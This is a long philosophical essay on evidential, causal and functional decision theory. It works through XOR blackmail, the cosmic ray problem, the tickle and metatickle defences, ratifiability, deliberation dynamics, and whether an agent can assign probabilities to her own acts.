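The correlation that leads the evidential agent to pay exists only among people who receive a letter. In the street as a whole, payers and refusers are equally likely to have termites. But the predictor writes only to payers without termites and refusers with them, so among recipients, every refuser has termites and no payer does. Ordinary statistics has the same effect. If a college admits only applicants who are good at sport or mathematics, all the poor athletes among its students will be good at mathematics, even if the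 two talents are unrelated in the population, but no student could improve her mathematics by giving up sport.

Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, admit that some readers will be tempted to pay, and the temptation is easy to understand. Every payer with a letter in her hand has lost $1,000, and every refuser with one has lost $1,000,000. But the comparison leaves out the payers whose houses do have termites. They lost $1,000,000 too, and they hold no letter because the predictor had no reason to write to them. (Before any letter arrived, an evidential agent would herself choose to be bound to refuse.)

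### Two reasons for refusing

Causal and functional agents both refuse to pay, but they imagine different things when they consider paying. The causal agent notes that any infestation came before her act, so if her probability of termites is *p* now that she has the letter, it is *p* whether she pays or not. Refusing costs her $1,000,000*p* on average, and paying costs $1,000 more. If she knows that she will refuse, *p* is 1, but that gives her no reason to pay another $1,000. She thinks that if she had paid, she would still have received the letter, still have had termites, and lost $1,001,000. That would mean the predictor had made a mistake, which she believes it never does. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as an early sign of the trouble causal agents have in other problems.

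The functional agent answers the same question by saying the letter would never have come. A different output from her decision procedure would have changed the prediction, and so whether the predictor wrote to her, but not the state of the house. She therefore uses the whole table above in her calculation, including the cases without a letter, and finds that refusing is better by $1,000(1 − *t*).

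Soares and Levinstein present the functional agent's reasoning as a dominance argument, in which refusing is at least as good as paying whether or not the house has termites. They say that with termites she would lose $1,001,000 by paying. That figure is right for the world the causal agent imagines, but in the one the functional agent imagines, a payer with termites gets no letter and so keeps her $1,000. The argument still holds after this correction, because refusing is as good as paying if there are termites and $1,000 better if there are none.

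### The stock-trading version

XOR blackmail has an earlier form, which Soares and Fallenstein call evidential blackmail. The agent is a wealthy AI system that trades shares. It has invested in a company whose head is the subject of rumors, and it assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would force him to resign and cost the system $150 million.

An honest researcher has the system's source code and can predict perfectly how it will respond to a message. The researcher also finds out whether there is a scandal, and asks the system for $100 million only if there is no scandal and it would pay, or there is a scandal and it would not. The researcher explains all this in the message. An evidential system pays, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million to the scandal.

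A system that would pay loses an average of 0.004 · $150 million + 0.996 · $100 million = $100.2 million across the cases with and without a scandal. A system that would refuse loses an average of 0.004 · $150 million = $0.6 million. The evidential system pays $100 million in response to a risk that it would have valued at $600,000 before the message.

The fault looks minor in the termite story because the predictor asks for so little. An evidential agent facing an infallible predictor will pay any sum smaller than the loss she fears, however unlikely that loss was initially. The homeowner would have paid $999,999. With a 1% chance of termites, that would have raised her average loss from $10,000 to just under $1,000,000.

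The predictor does not have to be perfect either. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time about what she will do and decides whether to send the letter based on that prediction. With *t* at 1%, if she gets the letter and refuses to pay, the probability that the house has termites is 50%, because an infested house and a mistaken prediction are equally rare. If she gets the letter and pays, the probability is about one in 10,000. Refusing has an expected cost of $500,000 and paying has one of about $1,100, so she pays. She would pay even if the predictor were right only 52% of the time.

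### Bought news and self-fulfilling prophecy

The cosmic ray agent and the letter's recipient both choose the action that their conditional probabilities favor, and both end up poorer than an agent who refuses to choose actions for the good news they would bring. But belief plays quite a different role in the two cases.

In the cosmic ray problem, the agent's choice depends on her starting belief *q*. She could end up with the $100 in two ways, one weighted in proportion to *q* and the other in proportion to 1 − *q*, so changing *q* changes the probability of a ray.

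To see what happens with the letter, let *s* be her probability, before it arrives, that she would pay, and let *r* be the predictor's accuracy. She can hold a letter and pay in two ways. Either there are no termites and the predictor was right about her, or there are termites and the predictor was wrong:

P(termites | letter, pays) = *st*(1 − *r*) / [*st*(1 − *r*) + *s*(1 − *t*)*r*]

Every term contains *s*, so *s* cancels, as does 1 − *s* in the formula for refusing. An agent who gives herself one chance in a million of paying therefore pays, and so does an agent who is nearly sure she will. The first agent expected to refuse, and was wrong. Her belief did not cause her to pay, so her payment is not a self-fulfilling prophecy. She paid for good news, and would have done so whatever probability she gave to paying, as long as it was not 0 or 1.

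An agent who knows exactly what she wants and how she reasons still pays, so Yudkowsky and Soares think the case escapes the tickle defence. On their version of the theory, she refuses only if she assigns paying a probability of exactly zero, because she then leaves paying out of the comparison.

Yudkowsky and Soares connect this with a complaint Joyce made in a 2007 paper. Suppose an evidential agent does well only after someone else has identified the best act and made her believe that she will choose it. Then someone else has worked out what she should do, and evidential decision theory merely permits her to go along with it. A theory of rational choice is supposed to identify the best act for an agent who doesn't yet know which it is.

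How much Joyce's complaint proves depends on the case. An agent who receives the letter would refuse to pay only if she were certain that she would refuse. Nobody could honestly give her that certainty, because without it she would pay. In the cosmic ray problem, ordinary uncertainty about herself is enough to make her take the $100, so nobody needs to indoctrinate her. The complaint applies there only to an agent who already has the bad belief and whose decision rule gives her no way to lose it.

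An evidential agent who receives the letter may pay even if she is certain that she will refuse. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, disputes the convention about acts of probability zero. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he notes that many philosophers reject the claim that such acts have no expected utility, and he sees no reason to think that any defined expected utility beats an undefined one. If he is right, an agent who is certain of refusing can still evaluate paying. She knows that the letter is truthful, so she would presumably still take payment as evidence that she has no termites, and she would pay.

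### The same fault without a predictor

XOR blackmail requires a mind reader, and some defenders of evidential decision theory distrust any lesson drawn from a case that involves one. Isaacs and Levinstein offer a case without a mind reader.

John's captors have privately tossed a fair coin. They will torture him if it landed tails and free him if it landed heads. First he spends two rounds in a cell, where a light flashes once per round. If the coin landed tails, each flash is red with probability 90% and green with probability 10%. If it landed heads, these probabilities are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the light so that it is certain to flash red in any later round. His captors then erase his memory. John now sees a red light, and he is certain that he will decide the same way every time he sees one.

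Philosophers disagree about how someone should reason when they can't tell which of two identical moments they are living through, and on one minority view John gains nothing by paying. To avoid that dispute, Isaacs and Levinstein add a second coin, which decides in which round the light is bright and in which it is dim. Suppose John sees a dim red light.

Imagine 2,000 prisoners in his position, half of whom face torture. If none of them pays, 900 of those who face torture and 100 of the others see a dim red light at some point, so a prisoner who sees one has a 90% chance of torture. If they all pay whenever they see red, the figures are 945 and 145, and the chance falls to 86.7%. Paying adds 45 dim red lights to each group, but the captors still torture 1,000 people. In the added cases, the bright light came first and was red, and the dim light would have been green if the prisoner had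 not rigged the device.

An evidential agent in John's place pays, because paying is evidence that his red light is one of the meaningless ones. In effect, he spends $1 to receive bad news more often, so that each instance is less bad. Isaacs and Levinstein compare him to a migraine sufferer who uses a service that warns her of attacks a day ahead. For a fee, the company will add false alarms. An evidential agent would not pay that fee for its own sake, because false alarms prevent no headaches. But when an alarm comes, she would be glad to learn that she had already paid it, and paying now may be evidence that she did.

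Isaacs and Levinstein consider this better evidence against the theory than XOR blackmail, since the only prediction in it is John's expectation that he will act the same way in similar situations. The case depends heavily on that expectation and on the loss of memory, although they also describe a version with twins in place of the erased memory. They accept that the verdict would probably change if a rational act had to remain the best one assuming one has decided on it, but their target is the original theory, which has no such requirement.

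### Which correlations should an agent keep?

Showing that evidential agents keep correlations they should drop does not settle which ones an agent should keep. The critics agree about cosmic rays, termites and John's coin, but disagree about much else.

Causal decision theory counts only the correlations that the act causes. Yudkowsky and Soares think this discards too much, and they illustrate why with two agents who reason in exactly the same way and sit in separate rooms. Each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $1,000,000 each, and if both defect, they get $1,000 each. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal agent reasons that her choice has no effect on the other's and that defecting brings her an extra $1,000 whatever the other does, so both defect and get $1,000 each. Many causal theorists accept this result, and whether it counts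 against their theory is part of a wider argument about what losing money proves.

An agent following functional decision theory would take into account the correlation between the twins' choices, because the same procedure produces both, but would ignore a correlation that is merely a coincidence. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, that both happen to be pink. If the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

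The functional rule gives the right answers in simple cases, but it requires the agent to suppose something mathematically impossible. If her procedure is a fixed mathematical function that returns "refuse" for a given input, it cannot return "pay" for that input, yet she must suppose that it does in order to evaluate paying. Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never say how her other probabilities should change under such a supposition, and he knows of no good model for this.

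Schwarz gives three reasons to expect difficulty. First, a functional agent who reasoned about Newcomb's problem as mathematicians do in a proof by contradiction could conclude anything. Mathematicians suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime number, and then accept whatever follows, but everything follows from a contradiction. The agent could conclude that the opaque box would be empty if she took both, and equally that it would be full or contain a round square. Second, he worries that her revised probabilities would break the laws of probability, because she would presumably stay certain of basic arithmetic while accepting a supposition that basic arithmetic rules out. Third, a supposition about what a procedure returns covers every occasion on which anyone runs it, and it is unclear whether the agent may hold fixed what the procedure returns in other problems. If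 she may not, she could choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different situation.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the difficulty as technical, not philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though it may well be impossible for it to be false. They add that an agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change. The comparison with mathematicians helps less than they suggest, because a mathematician doesn't know whether it is the conjecture or its negation that is impossible, while an agent who has worked out what her procedure returns knows that it couldn't return anything else. Soares and Levinstein grant that there is not yet a full theory of such suppositions, or of when two procedures are similar enough to vary together.

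This gap affects what the theory recommends. In a case from the philosopher Andy Egan, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like to live in a world without them, but she is confident that only a psychopath would press it, and she does not want to die. Soares and Levinstein say there are several ways to draw the functional agent's graph. They prefer one in which being a psychopath is a matter of how one would act in various circumstances, and so depends on her decision procedure, and on that graph she doesn't press. On another, psychopathy is a fixed condition that influences what she does, as a lesion might, and her decision doesn't affect whether she has it. The theory can't recommend anything until someone chooses between the graphs.

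Schwarz thinks that functional decision theory can also recommend acting on a correlation that should be ignored. Suppose a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. He would rather exist miserably than not exist. If the theory recommended against having children, his father would probably have had none, and he would not exist. So he has children. He makes himself miserable because his choice is correlated with his existence, even though his existence was settled before he began to deliberate. A functional theorist can answer that the father's choice depended on the shared procedure, whereas the termites did not. To someone who doesn't already accept that kind of dependence, the son's reasoning will look much like that of the woman who pays for the letter.

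None of this justifies the agent in leaving the $100. No one else in the cosmic ray problem runs or predicts her procedure, so a critic can use an ordinary causal graph, without impossible suppositions, to show that she should take the money. The same graph is enough to show that she should refuse to pay the predictor. But an evidential agent builds her hypothetical worlds by an exact rule, conditioning on the act. A critic who thinks that causal decision theory ignores too many correlations still has to supply an equally exact rule.

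## The defence from self-knowledge

Some evidentialists still condition on the act but dispute the probabilities that critics use. A doctor who hears that a stranger smokes learns something about the stranger's arteries, but a smoker who has already felt her craving may learn nothing more about her own arteries by lighting a cigarette. This argument is called the tickle defence. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed it in the early 1980s, and Jeffrey defended a version of it at about the same time.

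*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) traces the name to a thought experiment about Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent feels a tickle in her left little finger if and only if the million is in the opaque box. Once she has checked her finger, she knows what is in the box. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about it, so she may as well take both boxes.

### Noticing the craving

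To test the defence on the smoking lesion, we need a few more numbers. We will assume a population of 2,000 people, half of whom have the lesion. Cravings affect 90% of the people with the lesion and 10% of those without it. Whether or not they have the lesion, 80% of the people with a craving smoke, as do 20% of the people without one.

| | Smokers | Smokers with the lesion | Refrainers | Refrainers with the lesion |
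|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craving | 800 | 720 (90%) | 200 | 180 (90%) |
| No craving | 200 | 20 (10%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 740 (74%) | 1,000 | 260 (26%) |

As before, the lesion causes cancer 99% of the time, people without it get cancer 1% of the time, avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000, and smoking is worth $1,000. An agent who ignores her own feelings has to use the bottom row, where a smoker has a 26.5% chance of avoiding cancer and a refrainer has a 73.5% chance. Smoking therefore has a news value of about $266,000 and refraining has a news value of about $735,000, so she refrains.

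Now suppose she notices a craving. Her probability of having the lesion rises to 90% and stays there whether or not she smokes, so refraining is worth $108,000 and smoking is worth $109,000. If she notices that she has no craving, refraining is worth $892,000 and smoking is worth $893,000. She smokes in both cases, as a causal agent would. Statisticians say that the craving "screens off" the lesion from the act, meaning that among people with the same cravings, smokers and refrainers have the lesion equally often.

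Because the stakes are so unequal, the screening has to be almost complete. If smoking still raised her probability of having the lesion by more than about a tenth of a percentage point, the added risk of cancer would outweigh the $1,000 and she would refrain. That could easily happen if the lesion made cravings slightly stronger and she could only roughly judge their strength.

### Beliefs and desires as the tickle

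Many causes of action produce no feeling that a person could notice. Eells argued that a sophisticated agent always has other evidence, namely knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, which philosophers call a metatickle. According to Eells, a hidden cause can lead a rational person to act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. Someone who knows those beliefs and desires already has all the evidence about the cause that her act could provide.

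Khan sets the argument out formally. Let C be the hidden cause and T a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. If C influences the act only through T, then:

P(act | T, C) = P(act | T, no C)

Independence holds in both directions, so given T, the act is no evidence about C either. The state she cares about, such as cancer, is linked to her act only through C. Therefore:

P(state | T, act) = P(state | T)

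An agent who knows T then gives the state the same probability whichever act she considers, so her evidential calculation agrees with the causal one. Eells also had to rule out the possibility that C changes the agent's decision rule without changing her desires. He assumed she would consider any such influence negligible compared with her training and the other sources of her rationality.

Yudkowsky and Soares grant that the defence lets evidential agents choose correctly in the smoking lesion problem. It also makes them take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so it doesn't help evidentialists who think taking one box is right.

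Lewis accepted that the defence protects a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge, but he thought a decision theory should also guide people who can't tell exactly how strong their desires are. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, replies that causal decision theory is demanding too, since its users must identify and weigh every relevant causal relationship. He thinks a fair comparison uses the best version of each theory. By that standard, the cosmic ray problem is a good test of Eells's defence, because the agent in it can know her own mind perfectly.

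### A cause that acts after deliberation

The lesion influences what the agent does by influencing what she wants. The ray strikes after she has chosen a bill and changes only what her hand does. Her beliefs and desires don't reflect whether it is about to strike, so Eells's assumption about how hidden causes work is false here.

Self-knowledge makes her position worse. If her starting belief is 1/2, neither act is evidence of a ray, and she takes the $100. But if she looks inward and discovers that she is settling on the $1, taking the $100 becomes conclusive evidence of a ray, and taking the $1 becomes conclusive evidence that there was none. Looking inward removed the correlation between act and lesion in the smoking lesion problem, but here it creates a correlation between her act and the ray.

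Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the metatickle defence can be seen as pushing the agent's probability of taking one box to zero, after which she takes both. This certainty about her own act is harmless for Eells, who wanted her to take both. In the cosmic ray problem, however, she refuses the $100 because she is certain that she will settle on the $1.

The defence would work if the story were changed slightly. Suppose every ray produced a flash in the agent's eyes a moment before she chose. The flash would be a tickle in Eells's sense. If she saw no flash, she would know that no ray was coming, and she would take the $100 as long as she gave herself some chance of settling on it. In the original story there is no flash, so she has no sign of the ray until she finds the wrong bill in her hand.

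Huttegger accepts that the defence has limits of this kind. He says that an agent acts with integrity if her choice depends only on her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule that she considers correct. Evidential and causal decision theory can still disagree, he argues, when she expects something else to interfere. He regards such cases as special, and the cosmic ray problem is one of them. But anyone with a body has some small chance of failing to do what she decided, so a defence restricted to agents who are certain of their own integrity would cover almost nobody. (XOR blackmail doesn't even need a slip of this kind: an agent with perfect self-knowledge still pays.)

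### Ratifiable acts

Jeffrey turned the thought behind the defence into a revised rule. According to Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, he did so because cases like Newcomb's problem had convinced him that the act with the highest news value is not always the one to choose. His revised rule tells the agent to choose a ratifiable act, meaning one that still has the highest news value on the assumption that she has decided on it. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, gives the definition in symbols. Let *a*\* be the decision to do *a*. Then *a* is ratifiable if, for every alternative *b*:

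V(a | a\*) ≥ V(b | a\*)

To apply this test, the agent has to work out the value of doing *b* after deciding on *a*, so she must think she might fail to carry out her decision for some reason other than changing her mind. Jeffrey mentioned a stroke that stops a prisoner from confessing, and a secret dose of a truth drug that makes him confess after he has decided to keep quiet.

Sobel follows Jeffrey in applying the rule to two prisoners. If both confess, each serves four years, and if neither does, each serves one. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten. Each prisoner expects the other to decide as he does, so by news value he keeps quiet, preferring one year to four. But if he has decided to keep quiet, and confessing by a slip would be no evidence about the other man, then the other will almost certainly keep quiet too. Confessing would set him free, so keeping quiet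 is not ratifiable. If he has decided to confess, he expects the other to confess, and he prefers four years to ten. Confessing is therefore ratifiable, and causal decision theory also recommends it.

In the cosmic ray problem, the ray provides the slip, and the values are the familiar ones for an agent who is certain of her undisturbed choice:

| She has decided on | Value of taking the $1 | Value of taking the $100 | Ratifiable act |
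|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | −$900 | $1 |
| $100 | −$999 | $100 | $100 |

Both acts are ratifiable, so Jeffrey's rule permits her to take either bill. The test compares values only within a row, so it never compares the $1 she gets if she decides on the $1 with the $100 she gets if she decides on the $100. Telling her to take the ratifiable act with the higher news value wouldn't help, because her starting belief determines which act that is.

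Jeffrey himself had given up the rule by 1983 because of a version of the prisoners' case suggested by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. In this version, whatever stops one prisoner from acting on his decision will probably affect the other in the same way. A prisoner who has decided to confess would then take his own silence as a sign of the other's silence. Since he prefers one year to four, confessing is no longer ratifiable, but keeping quiet is. Jeffrey still thought that the prisoner should confess, so he concluded that the rule had failed.

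Sobel finds van Fraassen's version hard to believe, since a prisoner has no reason to think that he will have a stroke if and only if his partner does. The cosmic ray problem doesn't depend on such a coincidence, because the same ray makes the agent slip and sends her to the hospital. Jeffrey's test gives the answers he wanted when a slip is no evidence about anything else the agent cares about, but in this problem a slip is evidence of a $1,000 bill.

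### Deliberation as movement

A defender might still hope that the agent could think her way out. Eells and Jeffrey both assumed that deliberation would supply the self-knowledge they needed, but according to Huttegger neither explained adequately how. Skyrms proposed a model in which an agent's probability for an act changes as she thinks, rising while the act looks better than its alternative and falling while it looks worse. For the cosmic ray problem, with *q* as her probability of settling on the $100:

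dq/dt > 0 if V($100) > V($1)

dq/dt < 0 if V($100) < V($1)

If the two values are equal, *q* stays where it is. The model gives the direction in which *q* moves but not the speed, so suppose that in each round of thought the agent doubles the odds of settling on the $100 if it looks better and halves them if it looks worse. The chance of a ray is one in a million, and the tipping point is 9.1 in a million. One agent starts just below the tipping point and another just above. The $1 is worth about $1 to both throughout.

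| Round | Lower start: q | V($100) | Higher start: q | V($100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 in a million | −$67 | 20 in a million | $52 |
| 1 | 2.5 in a million | −$186 | 40 in a million | $76 |
| 2 | 1.25 in a million | −$344 | 80 in a million | $88 |
| 3 | 0.6 in a million | −$515 | 160 in a million | $94 |

After 16 rounds, the agent who started higher thinks she will more likely than not settle on the $100, and her confidence keeps rising towards certainty. The other agent approaches certainty that she will settle on the $1, and the value of the $100 falls towards −$900. An agent exactly at the tipping point would stay there, but any disturbance would move her towards certainty about one choice or the other.

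Newcomb's problem works out differently in Skyrms's model. He assumed, following Eells, that the link between the agent's act and the contents of the box weakens as she becomes sure of either act. An agent who starts out undecided leans towards taking one box, but the extra $1,000 starts to matter as she becomes more certain. She gets stuck just short of certainty, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts", as Skyrms put it. Only an agent who starts out nearly sure of taking both boxes ends up certain that she will.

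Eells replied that an agent may feel some urgency to act, and so won't stay undecided. Huttegger objects that this is no longer the same decision theory, because urgency is part of neither the agent's probabilities nor her utilities. Urgency also can't help with the cosmic ray problem, where the agent has no stable state of indecision to escape and hurrying only brings her to the wrong choice sooner. The link between act and ray disappears when *q* is 1/2 and is strongest when she is certain, the reverse of what Skyrms assumed about the boxes.

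Huttegger's own repair has more promise. He lets the link between the agent's act and the million weaken independently of her growing confidence about what she will do. As she deliberates, the probability of the million given that she takes one box and its probability given that she takes both keep converging, even while the two acts look equally good. Once the two probabilities are close enough, taking both boxes looks better, and she ends up certain that she will take both, whatever her initial probabilities were.

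If the two probabilities of a ray also met, the agent would always end up with the $100. But Huttegger expects them to meet only if the agent's attitudes eventually contain all the evidence that links her act to the state of the world. Her attitudes contain no evidence about the ray, so if she has settled on the $1 and still thinks that taking the $100 would be no sign of a ray, she is mistaken.

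Khan finds that an agent's starting point can also matter in another problem under Huttegger's model. Death, who is good at predicting people, tells Tereza in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or, at a small cost, flee to Aleppo. Khan supposes that her probability that Death will be in Aleppo given that she stays, and her probability that he will be there given that she flees, move at the same rate until they meet at their average. As in the cosmic ray problem, deliberation then makes her certain to choose whichever option looked better to her at the start.

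Sobel's popcorn problem shows that this can happen even when the act is no longer evidence about the state. A man in a cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He also believes that a message flashes on the screen, too briefly for him to notice, when and only when there is popcorn, and that he would go to the lobby only under its influence. If he goes, he will almost certainly find popcorn, so an evidential agent in his position plans to go. He then takes his plan as evidence that there is popcorn, which strengthens his reason to go. Even if further thought led him to stop treating his act as evidence about the popcorn, he would already be nearly sure that there was some, and he would go. Sobel thinks the sensible course is to stay seated. The man is probably wrong about the popcorn, whereas the agent who settles on the $1 is right about what she will do.

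### Could a reasonable agent start on the wrong side?

The evidentialist's remaining answer is that nothing in the story gives the agent reason to start out believing she would leave $100 on the table. She likes money, she can see which bill is larger, and Yudkowsky and Soares give her no history of choosing the smaller one. With ordinary uncertainty about herself, she would take the $100. If agents' starting values of *q* were spread evenly between 0 and 1, fewer than one agent in 100,000 would start low enough to take the $1.

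Self-knowledge can help even though it can't reveal the ray. If the agent has a long record of taking the $1 only because a buyer used to pay extra for small bills, she knows that this reason is gone, so her record is poor evidence of what she will do today. This is the tickle defence again, except that it screens off her record from her next choice. It doesn't help an agent who has the same record but doesn't know what caused it, or one who has heard from a completely reliable source that she takes the $100 only when a ray has struck. Such an agent has evidence for her belief, and an evidentialist has to accept that she should leave the $100.

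The belief also needs to be extreme only because the ray is so rare. If one choice in ten goes astray and the penalty is still $1,000, the tipping point rises to about 37%. An agent who has read that two thirds of people in her position settle on the $1 might reasonably start with a *q* of one third. For her, the news value of taking the $100 is about −$82, compared with about −$52 for taking the $1, so she takes the $1. If she keeps thinking, her modest initial doubt about herself will grow into certainty that she will settle on the $1.

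The extreme belief in the original story makes itself true, so the evidentialist can object only that the agent had no reason to adopt it in the first place. That objection relies on a standard for reasonable starting beliefs, which evidential decision theory doesn't contain. Evidentialists can fairly answer that causal decision theory doesn't contain one either, and that a causal agent who believed for no reason that the $100 bill was poisoned would leave it on the table. But a causal agent's unsupported beliefs about which bill she will take can't cost her the $100.

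## The view that a deliberating agent has no probabilities for her own acts

The cosmic ray argument assumes that the agent, while still deciding, has a probability that she will settle on the $100. Some philosophers deny that anyone has such a probability. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that someone choosing among several options should not assign a probability to her taking any of them. Spohn held much the same view. He wrote that probably anyone would find it "absurd" to say that a person has probabilities for things he can do or not do as he likes.

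The claim covers only the act the agent is now deliberating about. Other people may estimate how likely she is to take the $100, and she may estimate what she will do next week. But if the claim is true, she has no starting belief *q*, so the formula for the probability of a ray given that she takes the $100 gives no value.

### Bets on one's own act

Theorists often measure how strongly a person believes something by the odds at which she would bet on it. If she would pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, her probability of rain is 0.7. Spohn argued that this method fails for her own present acts. Suppose an agent is choosing between the two bills, with no rays involved. Someone offers her a ticket that costs $1 and pays $20 if she takes the $1 bill. She declines, because using it would leave her with only $20. If the ticket instead costs $10 and pays $200, she buys it,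 takes the $1 bill and leaves with $191. The odds are the same, so her answer depends on the size of the gain and can't be used to measure how likely she thought she was to take the $1 bill.

Levi considers a ticket that pays out if the agent takes the $100, the option she already prefers. She should buy it at any price below the payout, since she can then take the $100 and collect. Her betting rate on taking the $100 is therefore 1. If betting rates are probabilities, she is certain that she will take the $100 before she has finished deciding whether to take it.

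In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Wlodek Rabinowicz examines both men's arguments and concludes that when the offer of a bet changes the probability of the event, betting rates no longer measure that probability, but the probability may still exist. Hájek's example in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* is that he is confident he will fall asleep tonight, but would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so.

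Levi replies that his argument always assumed that the same probabilities are used to set betting rates and to calculate expected values. A person could have probabilities for her own acts that she used for neither purpose, but he thinks they would be useless to her in deliberation. That is true if she follows causal decision theory, but if she follows evidential decision theory, changing *q* from 0 to 1 raises the news value of the $100 from −$900 to $100. As Hájek says in answer to Spohn, Jeffrey's theory on its usual reading gives these probabilities a role. Levi takes this as a reason to reject Jeffrey's theory.

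### When an act stops being an option

The purpose of a decision rule is to narrow a set of options down to the acceptable ones. Levi further argues that if the agent is certain she will choose rationally, she can no longer regard the unacceptable options as possible, so the rule has nothing left to exclude. To avoid this, he holds that she has no probabilities for what she will choose.

Hájek disputes several steps of this argument. Rational people need not be certain that they will choose rationally, since their evidence about themselves is incomplete and they might lapse before they choose. Even someone who is certain of this may not have worked out which option is rational. And people can be able to do something even when they are certain they won't. For example, a diner who is sure he will order red wine can still order white.

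That last reply seems right about the cosmic ray agent. Nothing prevents her from settling on the $100, however sure she is that she won't. Levi's weaker principle, that she must regard every option as a serious possibility, wouldn't help her. He allows serious possibilities to have probability zero, and even if he didn't, a *q* of five in a million would be low enough to make her take the $1. To block the prophecy, he needs the stronger claim that she has no probabilities for her own acts.

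### Deciding instead of predicting

Huw Price, an evidentialist, argues that an agent has no evidence, from her own point of view, about how she will choose. He follows Frank Ramsey, who called his own present action "the only ultimate contingency". On this view, her act may be a sign of something in the past to other people, but while she is choosing it is up to her. Hájek objects that she has more evidence than anyone else. She knows how she chose before and how similar people choose, and she may notice a slight inclination that nobody else can detect. If this evidence gives her special authority about what she will do, it seems odd that onlookers may assign a probability to her act when she may not.

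Liu and Price (2019) answer in *Heart of DARCness* that the agent does have a special source of knowledge, namely the process of deciding, which takes the place of prediction. They build on the philosopher Richard Moran's account of self-knowledge. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you think about the weather, not your state of mind. Similarly, if a guesthouse owner asks whether you expect to order toast today, you can answer only by deciding whether to order it, though you could answer the same question about tomorrow by considering your habits.

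*Prediction and Decision* (2026) similarly distinguishes predicting an act from deciding on it. According to the paper, a decision also gives you a view of your future, but one based on your reasons for acting and not on evidence of what is likely. In its example, a volunteer has a brain chip that lets scientists control her thoughts. When they tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime, she predicts that she will go, but this is different from deciding to go.

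People do seem to predict their own choices while making them, and they often need to. Hájek describes someone choosing between jobs at two universities when one raises its offer by $10,000. She becomes more likely to accept that offer, although she is still weighing other things. If she has to decide this week whether to renew her apartment lease, she will want to know how much more likely. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) also concludes that the usual arguments don't justify a complete ban on using such predictions. It adds that what a fully rational and strong-willed person would do still matters, even to someone who expects to fall short.

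Joyce went further in 2002, arguing that deliberation requires self-prediction. Liu and Price set out his reasoning in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019). To regard an act as under her control, an agent must think that deciding on it would bring it about. As she deliberates, she becomes more confident that she will decide on whichever act looks better, and she has decided when she is certain. She doesn't need prior evidence for this belief, because having it makes it true.

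But Joyce also holds that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely (unlikely) to A, so I should A". An act's probability must not enter into the calculation of its expected utility. Liu and Price therefore consider his disagreement with Levi largely verbal. Joyce calls a half-formed intention a belief and Levi does not, but both let the agent set aside earlier evidence about what she is likely to do. In *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), Vavova replies to Hájek that he missed the most plausible version of the view and the best argument for it.

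Whether *q* may guide the agent's choice matters more to the cosmic ray problem than whether she has one. Joyce allows her to have a *q* but excludes it from the calculation, while Jeffrey's formula includes it. An evidentialist who agrees with Joyce about the fallacy therefore needs another way to find the probability of a ray given that she takes the $100.

### The ray without a starting belief

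One way to do without probabilities for acts is to treat conditional probabilities as basic, as Hájek prefers to do anyway. The agent can then assign a probability to a cosmic ray given that she takes the $100, without first having a probability for taking it. Levi accepts versions of expected utility theory that use only the probabilities of consequences given each act.

This doesn't work for the original story. Let *x* be the probability of a ray that she assigns, given that she takes the $100. The story already fixes *ε* and what a ray does, so rearranging the earlier formula gives:

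q / (1−q) = [ε / (1−ε)] · (1−x) / x

If the ray has a one-in-a-million chance of striking, an *x* of 0.5 implies that *q* is one in a million, and an *x* of one in a million implies that *q* is 1/2. So any value she assigns to *x* also fixes a value for *q*. If she has no *q*, she has no *x* either, and she can't use evidential decision theory to decide which bill to take.

She could avoid the difficulty by conditioning on settling on a bill instead of on taking it. Levi says that an option must be something the agent is sure to carry out if she chooses it. Because of the ray, taking a bill doesn't meet that condition, but settling on one does. The story directly gives the probability of a ray as *ε* whichever bill she settles on, so she settles on the $100. But an agent with a tiny *q* who conditioned on settling would do the same, so changing what she conditions on is enough to make her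 settle on the $100, without denying that she has a *q*.

Price instead fixes the conditional probabilities from the agent's own standpoint. Liu and Price quote his 1993 proposal that free actions are "probabilistically independent of everything except their effects". A ray is not an effect of taking the $100, so its probability stays at *ε* whichever bill she considers, and she takes the $100. A causal agent gets the same result by intervening on her act, but Price gets it by changing the probabilities in the evidential formula. A critic can point out that setting *x* to *ε* in the equation above makes *q* equal to 1/2, as if the agent were perfectly undecided. Price can answer that the equation describes an onlooker's probabilities, and that the agent isn't predicting her own act.

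The difference between these approaches is clearer in XOR blackmail. The probability that the agent would pay cancels out of the formula for the chance of termites given that she pays, so she can work out that chance without having a probability for paying. If she treats conditional probabilities as basic, she pays because paying is evidence that she has no termites, whereas under Price's 1993 rule she refuses because paying has no effect on termites.

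### What happens to Newcomb's problem

An evidentialist who treats conditional probabilities as basic can still take one box. She assigns a probability of 0.99 to a full box given that she takes one, and 0.01 given that she takes both. The news values are the same as before, and she hasn't used a probability for her own act.

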